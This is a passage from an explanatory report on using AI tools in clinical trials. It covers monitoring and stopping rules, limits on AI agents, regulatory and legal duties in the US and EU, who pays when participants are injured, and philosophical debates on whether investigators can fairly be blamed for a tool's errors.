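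An AI limited to a narrow range also misses problems outside it. Six of the 11 people in that study with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result because the software looks only for diabetic eye disease. A participant who hears that her exam was normal may skip the appointment at which a doctor would have noticed the other problem.

Limits on time can help too. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, researchers made the chatbot available only during scheduled sessions to standardise the treatment, but a schedule also lets a site make sure that somebody is on duty. The locked dispenser could have a similar limit, withholding at most one tablet before a doctor takes over.

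When a case falls outside the limits, the tool should pass it to a person who can act. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. That workload is manageable, but the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so it did not test the response to a real emergency. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor a chatbot's conversations and receive alerts about harmful content, but they received none. There may have been nothing harmful to report, or the software may have failed to recognise it. Someone has to read a sample of the unflagged conversations to find out.

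A stopping rule sets how many errors researchers will accept before suspending the tool. Suppose a screening trial expects a sensitivity of 87%, and its protocol requires suspending the software if it misses six or more of the first 20 people with disease. Software that performed as expected would trigger the rule by chance about 4% of the time, but software whose sensitivity had fallen to 70% would trigger it only about 58% of the time. In a population like that of ACCESS, where roughly one participant in eight had disease on the specialist's reading, finding the first 20 cases would take about 160 participants. Researchers can calculate or simulate these figures beforehand, as they do for adaptive allocation, and choose a stricter rule if the first one is inadequate.

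This stopping rule works only if someone checks the negative results, because otherwise nobody will know about the cases the system missed. A trial that drops overreading to save money can therefore no longer apply the rule. Sullivan wants the protocol to name who can override or suspend the system. That person's bonus should probably not depend on finishing the trial.

Evidence about one version of a tool may not apply to the next. The makers of IDx-DR later paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. A change this large warranted a new study, and they ran one at eight US practices, reported in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The paper calls the study preregistered, but it was registered on 29 March 2023, after enrolment began on 3 March.

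Small changes are more difficult, because no sponsor will repeat a trial after every software patch. Sullivan suggests that ethics review should specify which changes require new validation, new consent information, further subgroup analysis or independent review. The simplest policy is to lock the model until the last participant finishes, except for urgent safety fixes. That may be impossible if the tool relies on a language model that another company can update or retire.

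Average accuracy can hide poor performance in one group, so researchers need to monitor groups separately. A single trial is often too small for this. The AI group in ACCESS included only five Hispanic participants, too few to show whether the software worked as well for them. Researchers should also monitor what happens after the diagnosis. The participants in ACCESS who did not see an eye-care provider after a positive result were more often Black and more often on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. The numbers were too small to rule out chance, but if the pattern is real, these groups would get less follow-up care even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

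A diagnosis is of little use to someone who cannot get treatment. Nine of the 25 people with a positive result in ACCESS had not seen an eye-care provider six months later. One Delphi panellist asked whether researchers may only observe how many children get care or must book the appointments. In ACCESS, booking everyone's appointments would have changed the result, because follow-through was one of the trial's outcomes. A reasonable compromise is to measure attendance after a fixed period, perhaps two months, and then help everyone who has not been seen. Sullivan also proposes that each site document its capacity for referrals before enrolment, and that the trial's budget show who pays for confirmatory tests and treatment.

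### What AI agents would add

Each tool described so far does one job, whereas an AI agent, usually built on a language model, plans and carries out a series of steps using other software. At a trial site, it might read a patient's record, decide that she is eligible, book her first visit, order the blood tests and adjust her dose when the results arrive.

Errors can accumulate over such a sequence. If an agent performs each of ten steps correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right for only about 82% of participants. In practice the errors may be related, because each step builds on the one before. An agent that misreads a kidney test when it checks eligibility may later use the same wrong value to set the dose. If the agent also writes the study log, it may repeat the error there, and an auditor who relies on the log will not find it.

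No study from 2026 appears to have let an agent make decisions about participants without human review. The evidence would not justify doing so, since Wójcik and colleagues advise against autonomous action on critical tasks even for simpler tools. TrialTriage, which emails investigators about ambiguous cases, has some features of an agent but has not been tested on real patients.

A site that wanted to try an agent could restrict its permissions instead of reviewing every step. For example, it could let the agent read records and draft orders but give it no means of issuing an order or editing the log. Simulation would help less than with response-adaptive randomisation. An allocation rule typically depends on a few numbers, such as how many people recovered on each drug, so statisticians can test it on almost any result the trial might produce. An agent works from free-text notes and chooses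 its own next step, so nobody can list in advance every situation it might meet.

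## Who answers in law for a decision that a tool made?

Under research law, only people and organisations have duties, so no regulator can discipline the locked dispenser in the heart-failure example if it withholds a tablet that a participant needed. A person who lets software make a decision keeps whatever duty she had. In a drug trial, that duty usually belongs to the investigator or the sponsor, depending on what the tool does and who brought it into the trial.

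A regulator can bar an investigator from research for neglecting her duties, but that does not pay an injured participant's hospital bill. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, comes from separate rules and may fall on someone else, such as the company that made the software.

### Duties in a US drug trial

*Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), in the government's continuously updated online eCFR, sets out the FDA's rules for trials of new drugs. The sponsor must choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need, monitor the trial and make sure it follows the agreed plan. It must also promptly tell the FDA and all investigators about significant new risks. The investigator must follow the plan, obtain consent, control the supply of the drug, and protect the rights, safety and welfare of the participants in her care.

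These duties do not depend on how anyone reaches a decision. If a coordinator enrols a man with failing kidneys because a screening tool passed him, the investigator has the same duty to protect him as if the coordinator had misread the chart herself.

Before joining a trial, the investigator signs a form promising to conduct or supervise it personally and to make sure that everyone who helps her knows their obligations. On the form she also lists the hospital, the laboratories, the IRB and the sub-investigators, who are the other members of her team. She does not have to list software, so a sponsor could receive complete paperwork without learning that a language model screens the site's patients.

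Some of the more detailed rules are hard to apply to AI. An investigator may give the drug only to participants whom she or a sub-investigator supervises. Software that released doses by itself would still need a human supervisor, but the rules do not define supervision, so it is unclear whether reading a notice after each dose would be enough.

She must also keep a case history for each participant, with all the observations and data relevant to the trial. A risk score that led someone to change a dose seems to belong there, along with the reviewer's response to it. FDA inspectors may copy and check these records, and without the score they might not be able to tell why the dose changed.

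The investigator may not change the research without the IRB's approval unless participants face an apparent immediate hazard. An update that makes the dispenser lock at a lower estimated risk arguably changes the research, because some participants will miss tablets they would otherwise have taken. If the vendor installs the update overnight, the investigator could break the rule without knowing it.

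The sponsor's duties have a potentially more serious gap. A sponsor that determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected studies within five working days. That deadline does not clearly apply if the drug is safe but the dosing software is dangerous. Under the ICH E6(R3) guideline, which the European Medicines Agency reissued in July 2026, sponsors should act promptly on immediate hazards to participants, and this is not limited to hazards from the drug.

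### When reliance on a tool could end a career

The FDA can disqualify an investigator who "repeatedly or deliberately" breaks the rules or submits false information. According to the eCFR, the agency first sends the investigator a written notice and lets them explain. If it does not accept the explanation, the investigator can have a hearing. A disqualified investigator may not receive experimental products or run any study that supports an application to the FDA, whether for a drug, a medical device or a food additive.

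An investigator who relied once on a plausible but wrong output is unlikely to meet this threshold, but one who approved draft orders for a year without reading them might, because she would have repeatedly failed to protect the participants in her care. The rules don't specify how much reliance on a tool is too much.

Disqualifying an investigator can also affect the sponsor's trial or product. The FDA examines whether the investigator's data were essential to a trial or an approval. If the remaining data are inadequate, it can end the trial or withdraw the product. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to check how sites use AI, in addition to their legal duty to monitor the sites. A sponsor that discovers an investigator breaking the rules must either get the investigator to comply or end her participation.

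Boston University's *Responsibilities, Ethics, and Regulations for Human Subjects Research* holds investigators accountable for violations that result from inadequate supervision. It recommends a written supervision plan that includes a way to check delegated tasks, such as repeating selected assessments. For a screening tool, a blind second review of sampled charts would serve as that check.

### Why a contractor can take over a duty but software cannot

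Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation, a company that runs some or all of a trial for them. Under the eCFR, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to such a company in writing. The company must meet those obligations, and the FDA can act against it as it would against a sponsor. The sponsor keeps any obligation that the written transfer does not cover.

The regulations define a contract research organisation as "a person" that assumes a sponsor's obligations as an independent contractor. That person can be a company, but an investigator must be an individual. Software is not a person in either sense, and it cannot agree to an obligation, attend a hearing or lose its eligibility to do research. Transferring obligations to software would therefore leave the FDA with nobody to act against.

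The vendor of an AI tool is a company, so it could take over a sponsor's duty if both sides put this in writing. It might agree to monitor trial sites with its own software. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* requires the sponsor's application to the agency to name the contractor and list the obligations it has assumed. But a vendor that only licenses its software to a sponsor takes over none of the sponsor's duties, even if it promises in the sales contract that the software is accurate. The sponsor might be able to sue for breach of that promise, but it would still answer to the FDA.

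This provision covers only the sponsor's obligations. An investigator can share work with sub-investigators and staff, but she has promised to conduct or supervise the trial personally, and the drug rules give her no similar way to transfer that obligation to a company.

ICH E6(R3) leaves more responsibility with the sponsor. Under the European Medicines Agency text, a sponsor can transfer activities to a service provider but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including any that the provider subcontracts. A sponsor that wants to use one trial in both the US and Europe therefore cannot assume that a written transfer ends its responsibility.

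The guideline also lets investigators delegate work to "persons or parties". The investigator should record who they are, check that they are qualified, make sure they understand the protocol and oversee them in proportion to the risk. The guideline defines a service provider as "a person or organisation". The delegation record should therefore name the coordinator who uses a screening tool, or the company that provides the screening as a service, but not the tool.

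Sometimes the sponsor chooses a provider for work that belongs to the investigator, such as deciding who is eligible. The investigator still has the final say on whether the provider is suitable and remains responsible for the work. But if a sponsor built one company's screening service into a trial at all 50 sites, an investigator who doubted the service might have to choose between accepting it and leaving the trial. The guideline expects the sponsor to give her information about the provider, and she would be wise to ask for the tool's error rates before agreeing.

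### Can a physician make a medical decision in advance?

ICH E6(R3) lets other qualified health professionals carry out medical decisions, but the trial physician keeps overall responsibility for them. This rule easily covers both decision support and AI-driven decisions that the physician really reviews.

Autonomous dosing is harder to reconcile with the guideline. The best argument for it is that a physician can decide in advance. If she approves a rule that halves the dose whenever a participant's potassium exceeds a set level, she has in effect made the decision for every participant who exceeds it, and the software only carries it out. The argument is weaker for a model that combines 200 variables, because she cannot know which participants it will affect or why. Approving the model's use is not quite the same as deciding each participant's dose.

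The guideline does not explicitly ban either arrangement. But a sponsor that relied on advance approval would need to show what the physician knew when she gave it and how she would find out if the model behaved differently.

### Who must show that the system works

ICH E6(R3) also covers computerised systems, which include AI tools used to run a trial. The sponsor or investigator responsible for a system must keep it validated throughout its life, meaning that they can show it works reliably. The European Medicines Agency text extends this to systems developed by other companies, so a sponsor or investigator cannot rely on the vendor's claims alone. It lists randomisation, dosing, dose changes and the collection of outcome data as functions that especially need testing.

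Responsibility depends largely on who introduced the system. A sponsor that supplies the potassium model should validate it, train its users and record who manages it. If a hospital introduces the model specifically for the trial, the investigator or the hospital should ensure the model meets the requirements. If the hospital already uses a system in ordinary care, such as its electronic records, the sponsor should assess whether that system is good enough for the trial before anyone relies on it.

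Updates need validation in proportion to their risk, and the study needs a plan for when the system fails. If a dispenser stops working on a Saturday, for example, site staff should already know how participants will get their tablets.

Sponsors should also give investigators timely access to the trial data they need for decisions about eligibility, treatment and safety, unless the data would reveal who is receiving which treatment. A sponsor that provided the potassium estimate but withheld the blood results would probably fall short. For AI-driven decisions, this provision gives the reviewer grounds to insist on data to check the output against.

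The guideline allows trial records to identify software as the source of data, and a log can attribute a correction to "the person or computerised system" that made it. These entries help people reconstruct what happened, but they do not change who is responsible for it.

### When the tool itself is under study

Different US rules apply when researchers test a medical device, including software that counts as one, on participants. These rules, set out in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), are meant to encourage useful devices and preserve scientific freedom, as far as safety and ethics allow. According to FDA's *IDE Responsibilities*, the sponsor of a study that poses significant risk must apply to the FDA and cannot begin until both the FDA and an IRB have approved the study. The sponsor must also select and inform the investigators, ensure proper monitoring, and promptly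 report significant new information.

The investigator's duties closely follow those in drug trials. FDA's *Investigators Responsibilities Significant Risk Device Investigations* (1995) lists protecting participants, following the plan, obtaining consent and controlling the devices under investigation. Software that runs on the vendor's servers is much harder to control than experimental implants in a locked cupboard, because the vendor can change it remotely. An investigator could ask the vendor for a written guarantee that it will not change the software without her agreement.

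UMass Lowell's guidance for its researchers, *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, explains who decides how much regulation a device study needs. The researchers state whether they consider the study exempt from the device rules, nonsignificant risk or significant risk. If they propose nonsignificant risk, the IRB decides whether the study qualifies. A product already on the market can become investigational again if researchers study it for a new purpose.

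Researchers cannot settle a tool's status by labelling it. UMass Lowell warns that calling software "research only" or "wellness" is not sufficient if the study evaluates it for diagnosis or treatment. The same applies to software built by a student or laboratory, for which the university wants the protocol to state who acts as developer or sponsor and who has authority to change it.

Under the drug rules, someone who both initiates and conducts a trial is a sponsor-investigator and has the duties of both a sponsor and an investigator. An academic cardiologist who starts her own drug trial and writes its dosing software is therefore responsible for selecting the tool, monitoring its use and protecting the participants. The IRB reviews the study, but nobody else in the trial has a sponsor's duty to check her work.

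Many tools that help run drug trials are not medical devices, or fall under the exemption for some decision support. In those cases the device rules impose no duties on anyone, and participants then depend for protection on the drug rules and how the sponsor and investigator interpret them.

### Research outside drug and device trials

In federally funded research such as interview studies, the Common Rule places most of its duties on institutions and IRBs. Unlike the drug rules, it does not divide duties in detail between sponsor and investigator. Universities fill part of the gap. Boston University, for example, requires investigators to supervise staff and report unanticipated problems in any human-subjects research, not just clinical trials.

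Much AI research escapes most of the Common Rule. SACHRP observes that developers often use data collected for another purpose, such as medical records or social media posts, and that this use frequently qualifies for an exemption. Hospital patients whose records train a screening tool may never learn about it. Because they were not participants in the study that built the tool, nobody owed them an investigator's duties, even if the tool later works badly for people like them.

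If others will use an algorithm, SACHRP considers collecting data to train or test it comparable to developing a laboratory test, and wants the same degree of oversight. Some researchers maintain that such data collection falls outside the rules because it does not aim at general knowledge and so is not research. The committee accepts this only if the algorithm will never be used beyond the original dataset. Its advice to HHS is not binding.

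### European trial law and the AI Act

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (2014) divides responsibility much as ICH E6(R3) does. A sponsor may delegate tasks by written contract to a person, company or institution, but remains responsible, particularly for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. The principal investigator must assign tasks within her team without compromising either. An investigator must be a doctor or belong to another profession that the country accepts for the role, which excludes software.

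The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties concerning the tool, but it has two exemptions for research. It does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research on an AI system before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

A university's own program for measuring scans in one study is probably exempt. A commercial product that hospitals also use for ordinary patients is not, because its makers did not develop it solely for research. It is less clear whether software sold only to drug companies for running trials is exempt, because a trial is scientific research but selling software for it is an ordinary business.

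For tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions, the Act as adopted generally requires an approved plan, informed consent, qualified overseers, and outputs that people can effectively reverse or disregard. The locked dispenser might not meet the last requirement, because a doctor who unlocks it on Monday cannot undo a dose missed on Saturday.

The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems in general. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override or stop it. The organisation using it must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI can be high-risk if it is in a medical device that needs outside certification or if its use is on a separate list. Choosing participants for a trial is not on that list, so the duty probably would not apply to a tool that screens records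 and is not a medical device.

EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI in 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A one-year trial that starts now could finish before either date, leaving its participants to rely on trial law and data protection law.

### Is an eligibility score already a decision?

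Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. If such a decision uses health data, it is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

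Article 22 may apply to a sponsor's decisions even if a member of staff signs off every one. The basis for this is a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

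The court was partly trying to close an accountability gap. The lender generally could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and if the score had not counted as a decision by SCHUFA, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it either. A trial site that uses a vendor's eligibility score could leave a rejected patient in the same position as the loan applicant.

If staff at a European hospital never opened the charts that a screening tool rejected, Article 22 could apply to those patients even without the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling matters more for the charts that staff do open. A coordinator who confirms nearly every output in under a minute is arguably drawing strongly on the tool's output, and her signature may not make the decision a human one. The ruling would be much harder to apply to the potassium dashboard, as long as the investigator really weighs the estimate against the blood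 results.

The ruling probably applies to some eligibility scores, but it would be rash to assume that it applies to all of them. The court was considering whether a lender would enter into a contract, not whether a hospital would invite someone to join a study. The effect on the patient must also be significant. Being left out of a questionnaire about sleep does not meet that test, but being left out of a trial of the only promising drug for an advanced cancer plausibly does, although nobody has a right to join a trial and the drug may not work.

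If Article 22 does apply, the hospital may need patients' explicit consent, but a recruitment tool runs before anyone has approached them. The hospital could ask all its patients in advance whether they agree to automated screening, which would probably shrink the pool. Or it could have a person properly review the rejected charts, but it would then lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

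The SCHUFA ruling placed the duty on the company that produced the score. But if a hospital's vendor processes records only on the hospital's instructions, data protection law holds the hospital primarily responsible. The hospital would then have to explain a score that perhaps only the vendor understands, so the contract should require the vendor to help.

### Who pays if a participant is injured?

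Suppose the monitoring model clears a high-risk participant, and she has a severe reaction at home. She will have a hospital bill even if everyone met their regulatory duties.

US research rules require researchers to tell participants about compensation, but not to provide it. Boston University says the consent form for research with more than minimal risk must explain whether any compensation or medical treatment is available after an injury. If none is available, the participant would usually have to sue under state law and prove that someone was careless.

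The consent form cannot take that option away from her. US rules forbid wording that waives, or appears to waive, participants' legal rights, or that releases researchers from liability for negligence. ICH E6(R3) also prohibits this, and the European Medicines Agency text extends the prohibition to the sponsor's service providers. A sentence in which participants "accept the risk of software errors" might well break these rules. Staff who use a language model to draft consent forms should look out for such sentences, which are common in ordinary software terms.

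The three categories would probably lead to different arguments about carelessness. If the investigator confirmed a draft order without reading it, the software's log could be strong evidence against her. If she relied on a dashboard's estimate, she could argue that a careful doctor would have trusted it too. With the locked dispenser, the investigator made no decision about that tablet, so the participant would have to argue that it was careless to choose the dispenser, design it that way or leave it unsupervised. The participant might need evidence that only the vendor or sponsor has.

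ICH E6(R3) expects sponsors to insure investigators or cover their costs where the law requires it, except for claims that arise from malpractice or negligence. The sponsor's cover might therefore not protect an investigator who carelessly accepted a wrong output. Before the trial begins, she should check what the sponsor's cover excludes and whether her own insurer covers decisions made with AI.

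EU participants have an additional source of payment. The Clinical Trials Regulation requires each member state to have a compensation system, such as insurance or a guarantee, for damage resulting from participation in a trial. Sponsors and investigators must use this system, although existing cover can be enough for some low-risk trials. The regulation does not exclude injuries that involve software, but national law determines many of the details, including how participants prove their claims.

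A new EU Product Liability Directive will also make it easier to claim against the maker of a faulty tool. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

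The maker also cannot reduce what it owes an injured participant by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. If defective software drafts a dangerous order and a tired physician confirms it, the maker can still be liable to the participant in full, although it may try to recover some of the money from the physician or hospital. The maker therefore has less reason to rely on a human reviewer as its main protection against claims.

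A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect. A monitoring model with a sensitivity of 90% will miss one high-risk participant in ten even when it works as its vendor described. If the vendor disclosed that rate and the sponsor accepted it, a participant harmed because the model missed them may have a better claim against the trial's insurance than against the vendor.

### Duties by party and category

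The table applies these rules to a drug trial. Each party's duties under decision support also apply to AI-driven decisions and autonomous AI, so the later columns list only what becomes more important.

| Party | Decision support | AI-driven decision | Autonomous AI | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Her own decisions, her staff's work and participants' safety | Each output that she or her delegate confirms | Supervising a tool whose decisions she sees only afterwards | How much reliance on a tool counts as a failure to supervise |
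| Sponsor | Selecting and monitoring sites, and validating the tools it supplies | Giving reviewers the data they need to disagree | Testing dosing and allocation functions, planning for failures and acting on hazards | Whether the US five-day deadline covers dangerous software when the drug is safe |
| Institution | Tools that it introduces for the trial, and patients' data in the EU | In the EU, scores that its staff follow too closely to count as human decisions | In the EU, a lawful basis for automated decisions and a way to contest them | Who answers if the investigator cannot control a hospital-wide tool |
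| Vendor | Its contracts, any sponsor duty it assumes in writing, and defects that injure people | In the EU, the full harm from a defect, even if a reviewer also made a mistake | The same, with no reviewer to share the cost | What it owes participants if it has assumed no sponsor duty and the product has no defect |
| IRB | Initial and continuing review of the study | Changes to the tool that alter the research | Whether a proposed device study really is nonsignificant risk | Whether anyone must tell it about a tool that only helps run the trial |

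## Is it fair to hold the investigator responsible for the tool?

An investigator usually keeps her legal duties to participants even when software recommends what to do. But she normally deserves blame for following a wrong recommendation only if she could have known something was wrong and could have acted on it, and AI can make either impossible.

The same case can test each of the main arguments. Suppose the heart-failure trial raises a participant's dose after four weeks if a model predicts that the participant will tolerate the increase. The vendor keeps the model's workings secret. The model predicts that a woman whose kidneys are failing will tolerate the higher dose, and the investigator signs the order. Two days later her potassium is so high that she needs intensive care. The dose increase is an AI-driven decision, because the order could not take effect without the signature.

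### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that nobody may have enough control over a learning machine to deserve blame for what it does. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

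Nobody can write a manual that fully describes how a machine that learns will behave. A programmer can inspect ordinary software line by line, but the people who train a neural network can only test it and infer from its responses what it has learned. If it keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date, and it will inevitably make some mistakes because it learns by trial and error. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and, in a way its manufacturer could not have predicted, strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting.

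The argument is weaker if the sponsor locks the dosing model for the whole trial, because the vendor could then test that exact version on thousands of old records and report how often it wrongly clears people. Matthias rejects this kind of reply because a statistic does not guarantee that the machine will be right in a given case. That seems too strict. Doctors prescribe drugs knowing that some patients will react badly, and are still responsible for prescribing them. A sponsor that uses the model knowing that one clearance in 40 is wrong has likewise chosen to expose participants to that risk, even though it cannot say which of them will be harmed.

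Matthias also argues that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does, and this argument applies to locked models too. He discusses software that detects lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could confirm every diagnosis, but the software would be unnecessary if experts were available.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) describes a similar situation in Tanzania, where diagnostic systems are designed to replace human readers, patients are not told, and nobody can override the result. The paper treats the missing safeguards as a design choice. If so, somebody made that choice and can be asked to defend it, which makes the responsibility gap look less inevitable than Matthias suggests.

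In the dosing case, a physician was available, but that may not have helped. Trials would adopt such a model partly because it predicts better than physicians. It would then be odd to blame the investigator for not predicting better than the model.

### The person closest to the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that people will blame somebody who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

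One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred the level from a different tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off pumps the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

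Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation disengaged, leaving the flying to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on that plane.

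Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to both accidents, but she objects that public attention went no further than the operators. She also notes that US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. An investigator who has promised to supervise a trial personally is in much the same position as that pilot.

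Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the technician repeated the treatment. Patients and families sued the manufacturer. According to Elish, it mattered that the software had clearly malfunctioned and that the technician could not have noticed. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the fault.

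The dosing case is more like the plane crash than the Therac-25 accidents. A model that performs as the vendor promised will still sometimes be wrong, so an inquiry may find no malfunction, but it will immediately find the investigator's signature. However, Elish chose a few famous accidents and mainly examined how Americans perceived them. These cases show how a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often it does, and none of them involved a clinical trial.

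### Meaningful human control

An investigator can sign off on a decision without having controlled it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but has no real control. They write mainly about weapons but also apply their account to self-driving cars and, briefly, to healthcare robots. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing.

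Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts behind those reasons. For example, researchers found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was usually right but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A dosing model could fail in the same way if the healthy patients in its training data had few blood tests on record. It might then have cleared the woman because she rarely saw a doctor.

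Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the dosing model is unreliable in kidney disease but assume that a doctor will catch its errors. The investigator knows that she will have to answer for the dose but thinks the model works for everyone. Neither the engineers nor the investigator meets the condition, though a conversation between them might prevent an injury.

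An earlier decision can also make someone responsible. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible for it because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect a pilot to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. By that standard, an investigator who could not have spotted the error when she signed may still be at fault if she joined the trial without asking how well the model works in patients with kidney disease. If she asked and the vendor misled her, the vendor is at fault. Designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

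This account is more practical than the other two because a sponsor can use it before anyone is hurt. However, it leaves a lot to judgement, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no general threshold for how responsive a system must be and no rule for dividing blame when several people have failed.

### Does the gap exist?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. In the dosing case, for example, the woman could demand an explanation from the investigator, a correction from the vendor and payment from the sponsor, even if none of them foresaw the error. People often accept responsibility for harm they did not foresee. A dog owner who had no reason to expect a bite will usually still apologise and pay the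 doctor's bill.

Tigard's position is convincing for explanations and compensation, which do not require a culprit, but less so for punishment. Disqualification can end an investigator's career, and it would be unfair to disqualify her for an error she could neither foresee nor prevent. In a flexible process, blame might also fall on whoever is easiest to blame, as Elish fears. Matthias and Tigard may disagree less than they seem to, because "responsibility" covers both paying for harm and deserving censure for it. Matthias himself observes that society often shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance.

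Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome such gaps. If every option would wrong somebody, it may be a relief that no person has to choose. But the dosing decision was not tragic in this sense, because the investigator could have left the dose unchanged while she ordered another blood test. The woman had also accepted a risk partly for the benefit of future patients, so somebody owes her an explanation.

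### Four versions of the dosing case

How much blame the investigator deserves depends on what she could have known and whether she could have refused.

| What the investigator can see | She may keep the lower dose | The protocol tells her to follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blood results that show failing kidneys | She is to blame for signing, though the vendor and sponsor must still explain the model's error | She should have refused if the danger was immediate, and the sponsor is also to blame for the rule |
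| Only the word "cleared" | She is to blame if she could have obtained the results, or asked about error rates, and did not | She deserves little blame, and the sponsor and vendor deserve most of it |

If the investigator had the results and could refuse, she had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires. There is then no responsibility gap, and calling her a moral crumple zone would be too generous. The same is true if the results were one click away and she did not open them, because the test is what she could have known. Otherwise, investigators could reduce their risk of blame by not looking.

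Protocols usually leave the investigator some chance to refuse. The exception for immediate hazards would probably cover severely abnormal kidney results, but perhaps not a slight decline. In that case she could object in writing and ask the sponsor for an exception, but it would be harsh to blame her for not doing more.

As with the monitoring model, permission to refuse a clearance is of little use to an investigator who has no information to help her tell wrong clearances from correct ones. If she sees only the word "cleared", she cannot reasonably be blamed for missing the wrong ones. But she can be blamed for agreeing to work that way if she could have insisted on seeing the blood results.

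When the investigator sees only "cleared" and has to follow the model, her signature shows only that she was present. Elish's warning applies most clearly here. This is not necessarily a responsibility gap, because the sponsor chose to hide the results and require her to follow the model. There would be a true gap only if the sponsor and vendor had also tested the model properly, disclosed its limits and given the investigator what she needed, and the error had still been unforeseeable. That can happen, but cases in which several people could each have done better are probably much more common.

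### Who should answer for the error?

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes how each party in AI-assisted care can point to another as responsible. Developers say they only supply a tool, while the organisations that deploy it cite the vendor's marketing. Clinicians bear the liability however they use the advice. The paper builds on an observation by Habli and colleagues that nobody in AI-assisted healthcare robustly meets the conditions for moral accountability.

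One remedy is to hold the investigator fully responsible. The participant then knows whom to ask, and the investigator cannot use the software as an excuse. She also has a strong reason to question the vendor before she agrees to use the model. But she would take the blame even if the model showed her only the word "cleared" and she had no power to refuse. Punishing her would not improve the model, and the vendor could keep selling it unchanged to other trials.

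Another remedy is to make developers liable. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. Michael Abràmoff, whose company makes the eye-screening software IDx-DR, argued similarly in 2020 that a doctor may use autonomous AI for a diagnosis she is not comfortable making herself, and that it is inappropriate to leave her fully liable for the result. Both have an interest in the outcome. The AMA represents the physicians its policy would protect, and Abràmoff's company could win customers by accepting liability, although it would also have to pay for the software's errors.

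The best argument for developer liability is that developers can do the most to reduce errors, and having to pay for errors gives them a reason to do so. The best argument against it is that developers do not control how a site uses the tool. A vendor should not have to pay if staff enter the wrong patient's blood results. A rule that covers only autonomous tools also creates a loophole, because a vendor could require a physician's signature on every output and then claim that the tool was not autonomous. The dosing model already requires a physician's signature, so the AMA's rule for autonomous AI would probably not protect the investigator who signed.

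A different part of the AMA's policy assigns liability to whoever mandates the use of an AI system, if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk. In the dosing case, that might be the sponsor.

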